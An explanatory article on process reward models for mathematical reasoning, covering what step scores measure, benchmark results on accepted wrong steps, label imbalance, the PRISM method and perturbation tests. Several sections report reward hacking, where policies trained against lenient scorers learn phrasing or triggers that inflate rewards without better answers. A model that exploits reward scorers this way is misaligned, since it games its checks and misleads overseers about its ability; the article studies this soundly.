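# Which reasoning steps process reward models overrate, and why

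## What does a process reward model score, and when is a step overrated?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Developers usually build one by adapting a large language model. They apply it mostly to mathematics, where a second language model, the policy, writes its reasoning line by line before it answers. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole solution, usually the estimated chance that the final answer is right.

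Step scores are useful because they show where a solution goes wrong, which a single score for the whole solution does not. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for much later work in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people mark individual steps, trained a PRM on the marks, and used it to choose among 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote among the samples.

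PRMs can also give high scores to steps that look plausible but contribute nothing to a solution or ruin it. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, call this characteristic mistake "overcredit". A step is overrated when its score is higher than its validity or its progress warrants, depending on which the PRM's developers intend the score to measure.

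### From text to score

In practice, line or paragraph breaks determine what counts as a step, and these breaks do not always fall between inferences. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of solutions with human-marked errors, found that some policies broke their work into incomplete fragments while others put several inferences in one paragraph, so they had a language model move the breaks before any annotator saw the text. Without this correction, one score may have to cover both a sound inference and an unsound one.

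Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, score steps by inserting a special marker after each one and running the whole text through a language model once. At each marker, they pass the model's internal vector through a small network, which outputs one number for "right" and one for "wrong". A softmax turns the two numbers into probabilities, and the probability of "right" is the step's score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that each score depends only on the problem and the steps so far, which suits a PRM that has to steer a solution while the policy is still writing it.

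Training fits the scores to labels. Let *y* be a step's label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let *r* be the score, between 0 and 1. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

With cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the step is labelled right and about 2.30 if it is labelled wrong. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all labelled steps, and confident mistakes raise that average the most. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers alternatives, including squared error and losses that compare two candidate steps.

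Cross-entropy scores each step separately, so it never directly requires a right step to outscore a wrong one that the policy might have written in the same place. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this becomes harmful when most labels are positive, as in PRM800K, the human-labelled set from Lightman and colleagues, where 73.1% of steps are right. A model that could not tell right steps from wrong ones would minimise its loss on that set by scoring every step at 0.73. This arithmetic supports only a fairly narrow version of the argument, in which imbalance sets the default score for steps the model cannot judge but does not lead it to overrate steps it can.

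The labels come from three sources. People can read and label each step. A program can sample several continuations (rollouts) from the step and label it by how many reach the right answer. Or developers can prompt a general language model to judge each step.

Developers then use the scores in three ways. In Best-of-N, they sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest PRM score. In guided search, they use the scores before the solutions are complete. A typical beam search keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and continues only from the highest-scoring results. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, so training makes the policy produce high-scoring steps more often.

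Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, and the formula for combining step scores determines how much one overrated step can affect it. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, so every step counts and long solutions score slightly lower. Taking the minimum gave them nearly the same result, 77.6%. With the minimum, overrating a wrong step may remove the only low score that would have flagged the error. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the minimum for a PRM from the Qwen family and only the last step's score for one from Skywork. They do so because the Qwen model locates the first error, while the Skywork model estimates the chance of success.

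### Three meanings of a step score

That difference is easy to miss because both models output numbers between 0 and 1. A score may mean that the step is valid, that success is likely from that point, or that the step makes progress.

A valid step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Because later steps inherit an error, the paper labels the solution so far rather than isolated steps, and once a solution is labeled wrong, it stays wrong. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, however, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a model where a step can "break" a valid derivation and a later step can "repair" it by correcting the mistake.

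Success probability is the chance that a given policy will reach the right final answer if it continues from this step, so it varies with the policy. Because this is a forecast, *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) classes PRMs trained on rollouts as value models, the reinforcement learning term for predictors of future reward. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction, reserving the name PRM for models that evaluate the current step, but Gadetsky and colleagues note that the literature defines PRMs both ways.

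Progress is the change that a step makes to the success probability:

progress = success probability after the step − success probability before it

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows why the subtraction matters with an example of a beam search. One candidate step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a weaker position and raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the candidates with the highest probability of success retains the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because it credits each step with the progress made before it.

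Two PRMs with the same architecture and loss can produce scores that mean different things. Cross-entropy accepts fractions as labels, as well as 0 and 1, and the best score for a step labeled with a fraction is that fraction. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean "probably valid" in one PRM and "four out of five continuations succeed" in the other.

Researchers disagree about which meaning a step's score should have. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, hold that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not vary with the policy that continues it. On this view, a mistake still counts as one even if a capable policy notices it and recovers. Setlur and colleagues start from the purpose of search and training, which is to find right answers. A policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one,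 so a score for mathematical correctness may not be the most useful guide. Much of the dispute is about what the scores are for, since trusting the reasoning requires validity, but progress may be a better target when the only aim is more right answers.

### A worked example

Consider a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. What was the original price? The answer is $50. Suppose that a policy writes:

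1. The shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and we need the original price *p*.
2. So 0.8*p* = 40.
3. A 20% rise undoes a 20% discount, so *p* = 48.
4. Let me double-check: 48 is more than 40, as expected.
5. The answer is 48.

The mistake is in step 3. The discount was 20% of the original price, but the rise is 20% of the smaller, discounted price. Taking 20% off $48 gives $38.40.

The table shows what each kind of score should be. The probabilities are made up and assume a policy that solves the problem 70% of the time when it starts with no steps already written.

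| Step | Valid? | Success probability after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | Yes | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2. Writes 0.8*p* = 40 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 3. Reverses the discount wrongly | No | 0.15 | −0.80 |
| 4. "Double-checks" | True in itself, but the error stands | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5. Answers 48 | Follows from step 3, but false | 0 | −0.10 |

A score of 0.95 for step 1 is correct if the score measures validity. It is too high as a probability of success, and far too high as a measure of progress, because the step adds nothing to the problem statement. Step 2 should get a high score for validity and probability of success, and the highest score of the five steps for progress.

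Step 3 should score near zero on validity no matter who continues the solution, but its success probability depends on the solver. A stronger solver might sample four continuations and always keep a correct one if any exists. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this solver succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, a formula that Setlur and colleagues use for solvers of this kind. Its chance of success after step 3 is 0.48 rather than 0.15. A PRM that outputs 0.48 would accurately predict this solver's success but overrate the step's validity.

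The same solver also makes the measured progress of step 2 small, because its chance of success was already above 0.99 after step 1 and writing down the correct equation adds less than 0.01. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate policy, which they call the prover, and choose one that is neither so weak that it fails from every step nor so strong that it always succeeds.

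Step 4 makes a true statement in the form of a check, but $41 or $300 would also have passed. Whether it counts as valid depends on the convention. It contains no false claim, so it is valid if judged alone, but it should score low if judged as part of the solution so far, because it leaves an error in place. Zheng and colleagues regard correctness after the first error as ambiguous, so *ProcessBench* marks only the earliest error. Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after it from their training data, so a PRM trained that way gets no labels for steps like 4 or 5. The step's progress score is less debatable, because a check that could not have caught the mistake earns nothing. The table makes the score slightly negative on the assumption that a policy that has just "confirmed" its answer is less likely to revisit it.

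A real check would have shown that 80% of $48 is $38.40, and the policy would have gone back to step 2. Gan and colleagues would count the solution as repaired once the policy corrected the price, but under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, it would still be wrong through the last step.

### How researchers measure overrating

The direct method compares PRM scores with errors people have marked. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the earliest wrong step, if any, in solutions from twelve policies. At least three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added more, up to five in total, and discarded the solution unless three agreed. About 30% of solutions failed this or a related check, leaving 3,400. In the shirt example, annotators would mark step 3, and a PRM that scored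 that step above its cut-off for "right" would have accepted a wrong step. A PRM's false positive rate is the share of wrong steps it accepts.

Checking only final answers would take less work than having people mark each step, but it would miss many errors. Among *ProcessBench* solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. Annotators also often disagree about errors. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with errors that were kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%. Because the benchmark leaves out the most disputed steps, it may well miss some of the mistakes that PRMs overrate most.

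Human marks can show that a PRM overrates step 3, but not why. The cause might be the step's confident phrasing, its brevity, or the familiar look of the rule. Comparing average scores for steps with and without one of these features doesn't identify the cause, because features tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models in general, gives the example of negative reviews that also contain more typos. A reward model that penalized typos and ignored sentiment would appear to penalize negative sentiment.

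The remedy is to change one property of the text, hold everything else fixed, and compare the scores of the two versions. Tiwari and colleagues built thousands of such pairs from *ProcessBench* solutions, using eight kinds of edit. The score should barely move if an edit preserves the meaning, such as changing "compute the sum of the first three terms" to "add the initial three numbers together", but it should fall sharply if the edit inserts an unfounded assumption or swaps in a different problem. In the shirt example, one could delete "let me double-check" from step 4 and leave the comparison of 48 with 40; if the PRM's score drops, the phrase had been raising it.

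The comparison is valid only if each edit changes just what it should. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o write and verify the edits, and they inspected by hand the pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5. This procedure is better at catching faulty rewordings than harmless "errors". If an inserted assumption doesn't damage the argument, the score would stay the same, so the pair would not be inspected by hand and would count against the PRM.

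Reber and colleagues address the related problem that a language model told to change one feature of a text tends to tidy up others as well, such as grammar. They rewrite the text twice, first removing the feature and then restoring it, and compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Since both rewrites have been tidied, the effect of the tidying on the score should cancel if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature being tested.

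How to read a pair also depends on what the score is meant to measure. An inserted error should always lower a validity score, but it should lower a success probability only as much as it hinders the policy, which may be very little if the policy would catch the error. A policy that has just written "let me double-check" may also be more likely to find its mistake. A higher score for those words overrates the step's validity, but it may still be an accurate forecast of success. Sampling continuations from both versions and counting how many reach $50 would test that forecast.

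## How often do these models accept wrong steps, and why does that matter more than rejecting right ones?

In standard tests, several widely used PRMs accept more than half of the wrong steps while rejecting few of the right ones. The size and sometimes the direction of this bias depend on the test, the PRM and the score a step needs to pass.

### Tests with natural and planted errors

*ProcessBench* uses errors that policies made on their own. A PRM judges a wrong solution correctly if it rejects the step marked as wrong and accepts every step before it. It judges a right solution correctly if it accepts every step. Zheng and colleagues report both accuracies and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is low if either accuracy is low. A PRM they trained on PRM800K located the error in 53.1% of the wrong solutions to grade-school problems and accepted 95.3% of the right ones. On the Olympiad-level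 Omni-MATH problems, it still accepted 86.3% of the right solutions but located only 29.8% of the errors.

A PRM can miss an error on this test either by accepting the wrong step or by rejecting a sound step before it. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM located only 14.0% of the Omni-MATH errors, but it also accepted only 41.9% of the correct solutions, so many of its misses were probably premature rejections. The PRM800K model seldom rejected a step in a correct solution, which suggests that most of its misses were accepted errors.

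Directly counting the wrong steps a PRM accepts requires a label on every step. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of errors, such as a contradiction of an earlier step or a missing condition, into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps, about 16% of them wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found over 92% of the edits correct. Two of the nine categories cover redundant and circular steps, so a PRM that measures only validity scores lower for accepting some steps that are true.

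In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4o insert errors, but sorted them by the kind of reasoning they affect, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result. After another language model filtered the edits, 2,995 flawed solutions remained.

### Leniency is common but not universal

The table gives results from both planted-error benchmarks. The PRMBench figures for Qwen's PRM and for two generative PRMs, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, come from Agrawal and colleagues, and the other PRMBench figures come from Song and colleagues. The last column is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. A model that accepted steps at random would score about 0 however lenient it was, so the column roughly measures how well each model separates right steps from wrong ones.

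| Model | Benchmark | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | PRMBench | 95.4 | 30.7 | 26 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRMBench | 95.5 | 21.2 | 17 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | PRMBench | 83.3 | 50.9 | 34 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRMBench | 52.3 | 73.9 | 26 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRMBench | 30.1 | 79.7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o as judge | PRMBench | 82.9 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | Socratic-PRMBench | 90.8 | 42.9 | 34 |
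| Skywork-PRM-7B | Socratic-PRMBench | 22.7 | 93.0 | 16 |
| o3-mini as judge | Socratic-PRMBench | 82.6 | 69.0 | 52 |

Qwen's PRM accepts 69.3% of the wrong steps on PRMBench, or 9,109 steps. GenPRM accepts only 26.1% of wrong steps, but it rejects nearly half of the right ones and separates the two no better than Qwen's PRM. Li and colleagues tested general language models as judges and give separate accuracies on right and wrong steps for four of them. All four leaned toward accepting steps, though less so than Qwen's PRM.

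Skywork's PRM tends instead to reject right steps on both benchmarks, and the cut-off may be part of the reason. Its overall PRMBench score is 36.2 in one analysis by Song and colleagues and 65.1 in another, and a different cut-off could explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best for the model on grade-school problems, where it accepted 82.9% of right solutions, about twice its rate on Omni-MATH. A score that estimates the chance of success would produce this difference, since the policy may still be likely to fail after a sound step in a hard problem. Some of the model's apparent severity may therefore come from treating that estimate as a judgment of whether the step is valid.

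### How much label imbalance explains

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency to label imbalance in datasets such as PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are right but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Fewer solutions are right because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. If each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being right, only about 15% of six-step solutions would contain no error.

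Because of this imbalance, a PRM needs stronger evidence to reject a step than to accept one. A PRM trained on these labels starts from odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a step is right. If its scores are accurate probabilities and the cut-off is 0.5, it will reject a step only when the features it detects are at least 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones, so it will accept any step whose features don't help distinguish the two. This fits the *ProcessBench* results for the PRM trained on PRM800K, which located far fewer errors as the problems became harder, even though its training labels stayed the same.

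Label imbalance does not easily explain why a model still accepts many wrong steps after fine-tuning on balanced labels. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on pairs of one right and one wrong step, still with cross-entropy loss, and its false positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. Imbalance could still be the original cause, because brief fine-tuning may not undo what a model learned from a much larger set, but the result suggests that rebalancing the labels is a weak remedy.

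Imbalance also cannot explain why models accept some wrong steps and reject others. It lowers the threshold for accepting every step equally, so the difference must come from the steps themselves or from how people and programs labelled similar steps.

### The ceiling on Best-of-N

The case for treating false positives as the worse error rests largely on a result about Best-of-N. Suppose that a scorer can only accept or reject a whole solution, and that Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are right, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts, and *b* the share of right solutions that it rejects. Of all the solutions sampled, a fraction *p*(1 − *b*) are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*a* are wrong and accepted. As N grows, the chance that the scorer rejects every solution shrinks towards zero, so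 the accuracy of the pick approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

ceiling = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If the scorer never rejects a right solution, *b* is 0 and the ceiling is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*). With *p* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.69, that is 0.3/0.783, or about 0.38. Cutting *a* to 0.47 raises the ceiling to about 0.48. Sampling more solutions does not raise it, because the numbers of accepted right and wrong solutions grow in the same proportion.

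False negatives alone only slow the search. If 30% of samples are right, and a scorer rejects half of those but accepts no wrong ones, each sample has a 15% chance of being both right and accepted. The chance of finding at least one such solution is 48% with four samples, 93% with 16 and 99% with 32.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only delay convergence, but their proof assumes that the scorer never accepts a wrong solution (*a* = 0). When it does accept some, false negatives also lower the ceiling. With *a* = 0.69, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 0.38 to 0.24, which is worse than picking a solution at random. The ceiling depends on the ratio of *a* to 1 − *b*, so a developer gains nothing from a stricter scorer if it accepts fewer right solutions in the same proportion as wrong ones.

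The example is only an illustration, because 0.69 and 0.47 are step-level rates on PRMBench, before and after the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose. Rates for whole solutions depend on the number of steps and how the developer combines their scores. If every step had to pass and the verdicts were independent, a PRM that accepts 95.4% of right steps would accept a fully right 13-step solution only 54% of the time. A wrong solution would also be less likely to pass than a single wrong step.

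Real PRMs also give graded scores, and Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. With many samples, its accuracy depends on whether the solutions at the very top are right, which a false positive rate measured at an ordinary cut-off does not show. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, report a theoretical result that the accuracy a verifier can reach depends on how many right answers it still accepts when its cut-off is so strict that almost no wrong ones pass.

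Step-level accuracy predicts even less when there are few samples to choose from. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem and found almost no relation between the PRMs' benchmark scores and the share of right answers chosen (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0 on PRMBench against 65.5 for Qwen's, yet it chose right answers slightly more often, 74.3% against 73.4%. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so this result does not show that the accepted errors were harmless to the reasoning.

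### When the policy can learn to cause the error

Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula to argue that false positives are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to the scores. The formula does not by itself make false positives worse than false negatives. If training rewards high scores but penalises drift from the original policy, the best attainable policy multiplies each step's original probability by exp(score/β), up to a constant, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β = 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.3 makes it about 20 times as likely relative to a right alternative. Underrating the right alternative by 0.3 has the same effect on that ratio.

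A better reason for the asymmetry is that a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a false positive. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gained too little from doing so.

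*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared overgenerous and overstrict verifiers on a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. The policy had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that decided it. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision, so citing nearly every feature earned close to full marks. After training against this verifier, the policy scored 0.940 by the flawed measure, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. For a given rate of misranked explanations, overgenerous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as overstrict ones. Replication confirmed the direction of this difference but left its size uncertain. The task is very different from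 mathematics, and the flawed verifiers were hand-built rather than learned.

Evidence on random errors is mixed, as one would expect if the harm comes from exploitation. In Rad's code-generation experiments, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with a clean reward, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, even though the two noisy rewards separated right from wrong equally well. But when Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, added random errors of both kinds to the rewards for grade-school problems, they found false negatives more damaging.

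Even false positives that occur naturally can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on weak and strengthened program tests. Under the weak tests, false positives made up 8.8% of the rewarded attempts and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the policy had not learned to exploit them. The danger from an overrating PRM therefore depends on whether its mistakes follow a pattern the policy can reproduce.

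### PRISM and its premise

Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that aims to make right steps outscore wrong ones in the same position. Each training pair consists of a right and a wrong next step after the same earlier steps, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

loss = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

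PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues also treated later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. They trained on easy pairs first, then harder ones. They left out pairs in which the PRM already scored the wrong step higher, judging them too difficult to learn from reliably, so some of the most overrated steps were never used in training.

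On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that Qwen's PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Accuracy on wrong steps rose by more than accuracy on right steps fell, so this was more than a stricter cut-off. But the average score for the four categories of unsound reasoning stayed at 71.0, and most of the improvement came from the redundancy and circularity categories.

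The gains were weaker on the natural errors in *ProcessBench*, where F1 rose slightly on grade-school problems and fell on the other three sets. On OlympiadBench, PRISM located the error in 58.5% of incorrect solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of correct ones, down from 85.5%.

PRISM improved guided search and the selection of answers from multiple samples. The selection tests added up the scores behind each answer rather than taking the single best solution, so they do not test the ceiling directly. When PRISM was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, a small policy ended at 42.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM. Gupta and Joshi list what appears to be the same 31.2% run as a fall from 71.1%. If it is the same run, the policy trained with PRISM also ended up worse than it started, but its accuracy fell less.

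The method assumes that a true step written too early is wrong, which is doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of stating the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it. Zheng and colleagues would also count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. In the shirt problem, however, the answer, "*p* = 50", follows from the problem statement by one line of arithmetic. Using it as a lookahead negative right after step 1 would teach the PRM to score it below "0.8*p* = 40", although both are true and the answer makes more progress. When a solution computes two independent quantities, either could come first, so calling the later one wrong is a labelling error.

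The measured error rates fit this concern. Without the lookahead pairs, the same method had a false positive rate of 60.6% and rejected 7.2% of right steps. Adding the pairs lowered the false positive rate by another 13.5 points but raised the share of right steps rejected by 5.5 points. Some of those rejected steps may be sound inferences that skip a line. People could check a sample of the lookahead pairs to see how many of the supposed errors are valid next steps.

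## Why do fluent but invalid inferences pass?

While solving a mathematics problem, a policy wrote that 5 ≤ *x* ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ *y* ≤ −4. No number is both at least 5 and at most −5, so no solution can satisfy this step. The PRM still scored it 0.973, and the policy then reached a wrong answer. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute such scores to features that annotators and labelling programs tend to favour but that are unrelated to correctness, like stock expressions.

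The step looks right because, with the signs exchanged, it would read −5 ≤ *x* ≤ 5, a very common form in school algebra. But a single case doesn't establish the cause. If the familiar form raised the score, changing the wording of such steps should change their scores. If the PRM failed to detect that 5 is greater than −5, wording should matter little, and the PRM might still detect other errors in equally fluent steps.

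### Eight kinds of edit

Tiwari and colleagues edited *ProcessBench* solutions in eight ways that can be compared directly. Four edits keep the meaning but reword a step, lengthen it, shorten it, or reorder its parts. After any of the other four, the solution should lose some or all of its score. One puts the solution under an unrelated question, so that a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work appears to answer a question about the length of a red rope. Another changes the numbers in the question, moving Jeff's workplace from 3 miles away to 8, while the solution still uses 3. A third adds an unneeded false assumption to a calculation, for example that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20. The last deletes the question.

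The table gives the mean change in score for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
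| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Inserted false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Deleted question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Wording barely affects the scores here, since none of the four harmless edits moves the mean by more than 0.04. Errors affect them much more, at least for Qwen's PRM. When false assumptions were inserted, most of its scores either fell by a full point or hardly moved. If those were the only two outcomes, the mean change of −0.78 would imply that the PRM caught 78% of the assumptions and missed 22%. One caption in the paper describes this PRM as missing inserted assumptions, which can be true only of a minority of them.

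Skywork's mean drop of only 0.15 shows that its score is a poor guide to validity. The score may still be a good forecast of success, which is what this PRM predicts, because an unfounded assumption need not make success less likely. After the assumption about *a* and *b*, for example, the calculation continues as before and reaches the same result.

Changing the numbers in the question is a fairer test of both models, because a solution that uses the old numbers will nearly always give the wrong answer. Skywork's score should fall almost to zero, but it falls by 0.45 on average. The size of the shortfall depends on the scores before the edit, since a solution that started at 0.5 could not lose more than 0.5.

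The paper's text and its table of means conflict on unrelated questions. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with score drops clustering around 0.8, while Qwen's PRM mostly misses it. In the table, Qwen's PRM reacts more strongly. The two accounts of Skywork's PRM cannot both be right. The table gives its score change a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the table is correct, both PRMs often give high scores to solutions of a different problem.

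### Training a policy against Skywork's PRM

Fixed edits test only the weaknesses that researchers think of, whereas reinforcement learning can find others. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The only reward was the score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They used GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The mean reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

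The PRM overrated these solutions by any standard, since even an accurate forecast of success would have stayed below 0.05. The run is weaker evidence that the PRM damaged the policy's reasoning, because the policy solved almost none of the problems at the start. In a parallel run against Qwen's PRM, the policy ended up writing almost nothing.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, which it had not trained on, and reworded them. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641. Rewording lowered the latter to 0.472. They attribute the part of the gain that disappeared to style:

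style share = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

This calculation assumes that rewording would not have lowered the original policy's scores, and the paper reports no control for this. If rewording lowered those scores by *c*, the style share would be (0.169 − *c*)/0.395. With *c* = 0.02, the mean drop from rewording for the larger Skywork model in the edit tests, the share is 38%. The smaller model may well be more sensitive to wording, and with *c* = 0.10 the share is 17%.

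"Style" is also an imprecise name for what the rewording removed. Training selects text that scores well with one particular PRM, sometimes by accident, so almost any change to that text will tend to lower its score. The rewording came from a language model that writes fluently, so the reworded solutions should have kept their high scores if fluency alone had produced them. The rewording probably removed particular phrases or patterns that this PRM overrates.

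The other 57% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, may not have been deserved either. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved, and the researchers describe the trained policy's work as elaborate and flawed. Rewording would preserve a mistaken approach along with any real improvement. The 43% therefore roughly measures how much of the gain depended on exact wording, but the undeserved share could be far larger.

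The contrast with the edit tests is more informative than the percentage. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from Skywork's larger PRM by 0.02, while rewording solutions from a policy trained on the smaller PRM's rewards lowered the smaller PRM's scores by 0.169. Some of that difference may come from the size of the PRM, but a PRM can be stable on ordinary text and still have weaknesses that a policy will learn to exploit in training. Tiwari and colleagues also found that token strings optimised to raise the score greatly inflated the smaller Skywork PRM's scores for wrong solutions, but had little effect on the larger one and almost none on Qwen's PRM.

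### Solutions without their question

One explanation for the uneven results is that PRM scores depend on whether a solution is consistent with itself and depend little on the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, reached this view by editing the input to four reward models, three of them PRMs. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how far the score moved in either direction. For Skywork's smaller PRM, deleting the question changed scores least, substituting another question changed them moderately, and replacing the original question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Removing the second half of the solution also tended to change scores more than deleting the question.

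They then used the scores for Best-of-N. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. Skywork's PRM scored solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama PRM scored solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| What the PRM sees | Skywork 7B, best of 16 (%) | Llama 8B, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| No question | 67.2 | 31.1 |
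| Unrelated question | 64.7 | 23.2 |
| No PRM used | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Skywork's PRM improved accuracy by 3.0 points with the question and by 2.8 without it. Although the overall difference was small, deleting the question lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on one benchmark and raised it by 2.6 on another. The Llama PRM's improvement fell from 8.2 points to 6.3 without the question. Giving the PRMs an unrelated question removed nearly all of the benefit from Skywork's PRM and made the Llama PRM worse than no selection.

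Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge coherence more than they judge whether the reasoning answers the question. But deleting a question often removes very little information, because solutions tend to restate the question. In the shirt example, step 1 gives the discounted price, the size of the discount and the quantity to find, so a careful reader could grade the remaining steps from that step alone. A PRM could therefore give high scores without the question either because it ignores the question or because it can reconstruct it.

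Changing the numbers in the question helps to separate these possibilities. This edit had the largest effect on Xu and colleagues' scores and on both PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested, and a PRM that ignored the question could not have responded to it. So these models compare the solution with the question, at least where they can match one number against another.

In both studies, though, an unrelated question surprisingly lowered scores less than a few altered numbers did. The most likely reason is that policies often miscopy a number but rarely answer a question about rope with a calculation about walking, so PRM training data contains many labelled examples of the smaller mismatch and hardly any of the larger one. Neither study tested this explanation.

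If a PRM mainly checks for contradictions, that would explain why an error can survive to the end of a solution. In the shirt example, step 3 gives *p* = 48, and the final answer of 48 agrees with it. The PRM would have to catch the false rule about discounts when the policy first uses it, because nothing later conflicts with it. However, this explanation fits the opening case badly, because a range that runs from 5 up to −5 contradicts itself in less than one line.

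### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

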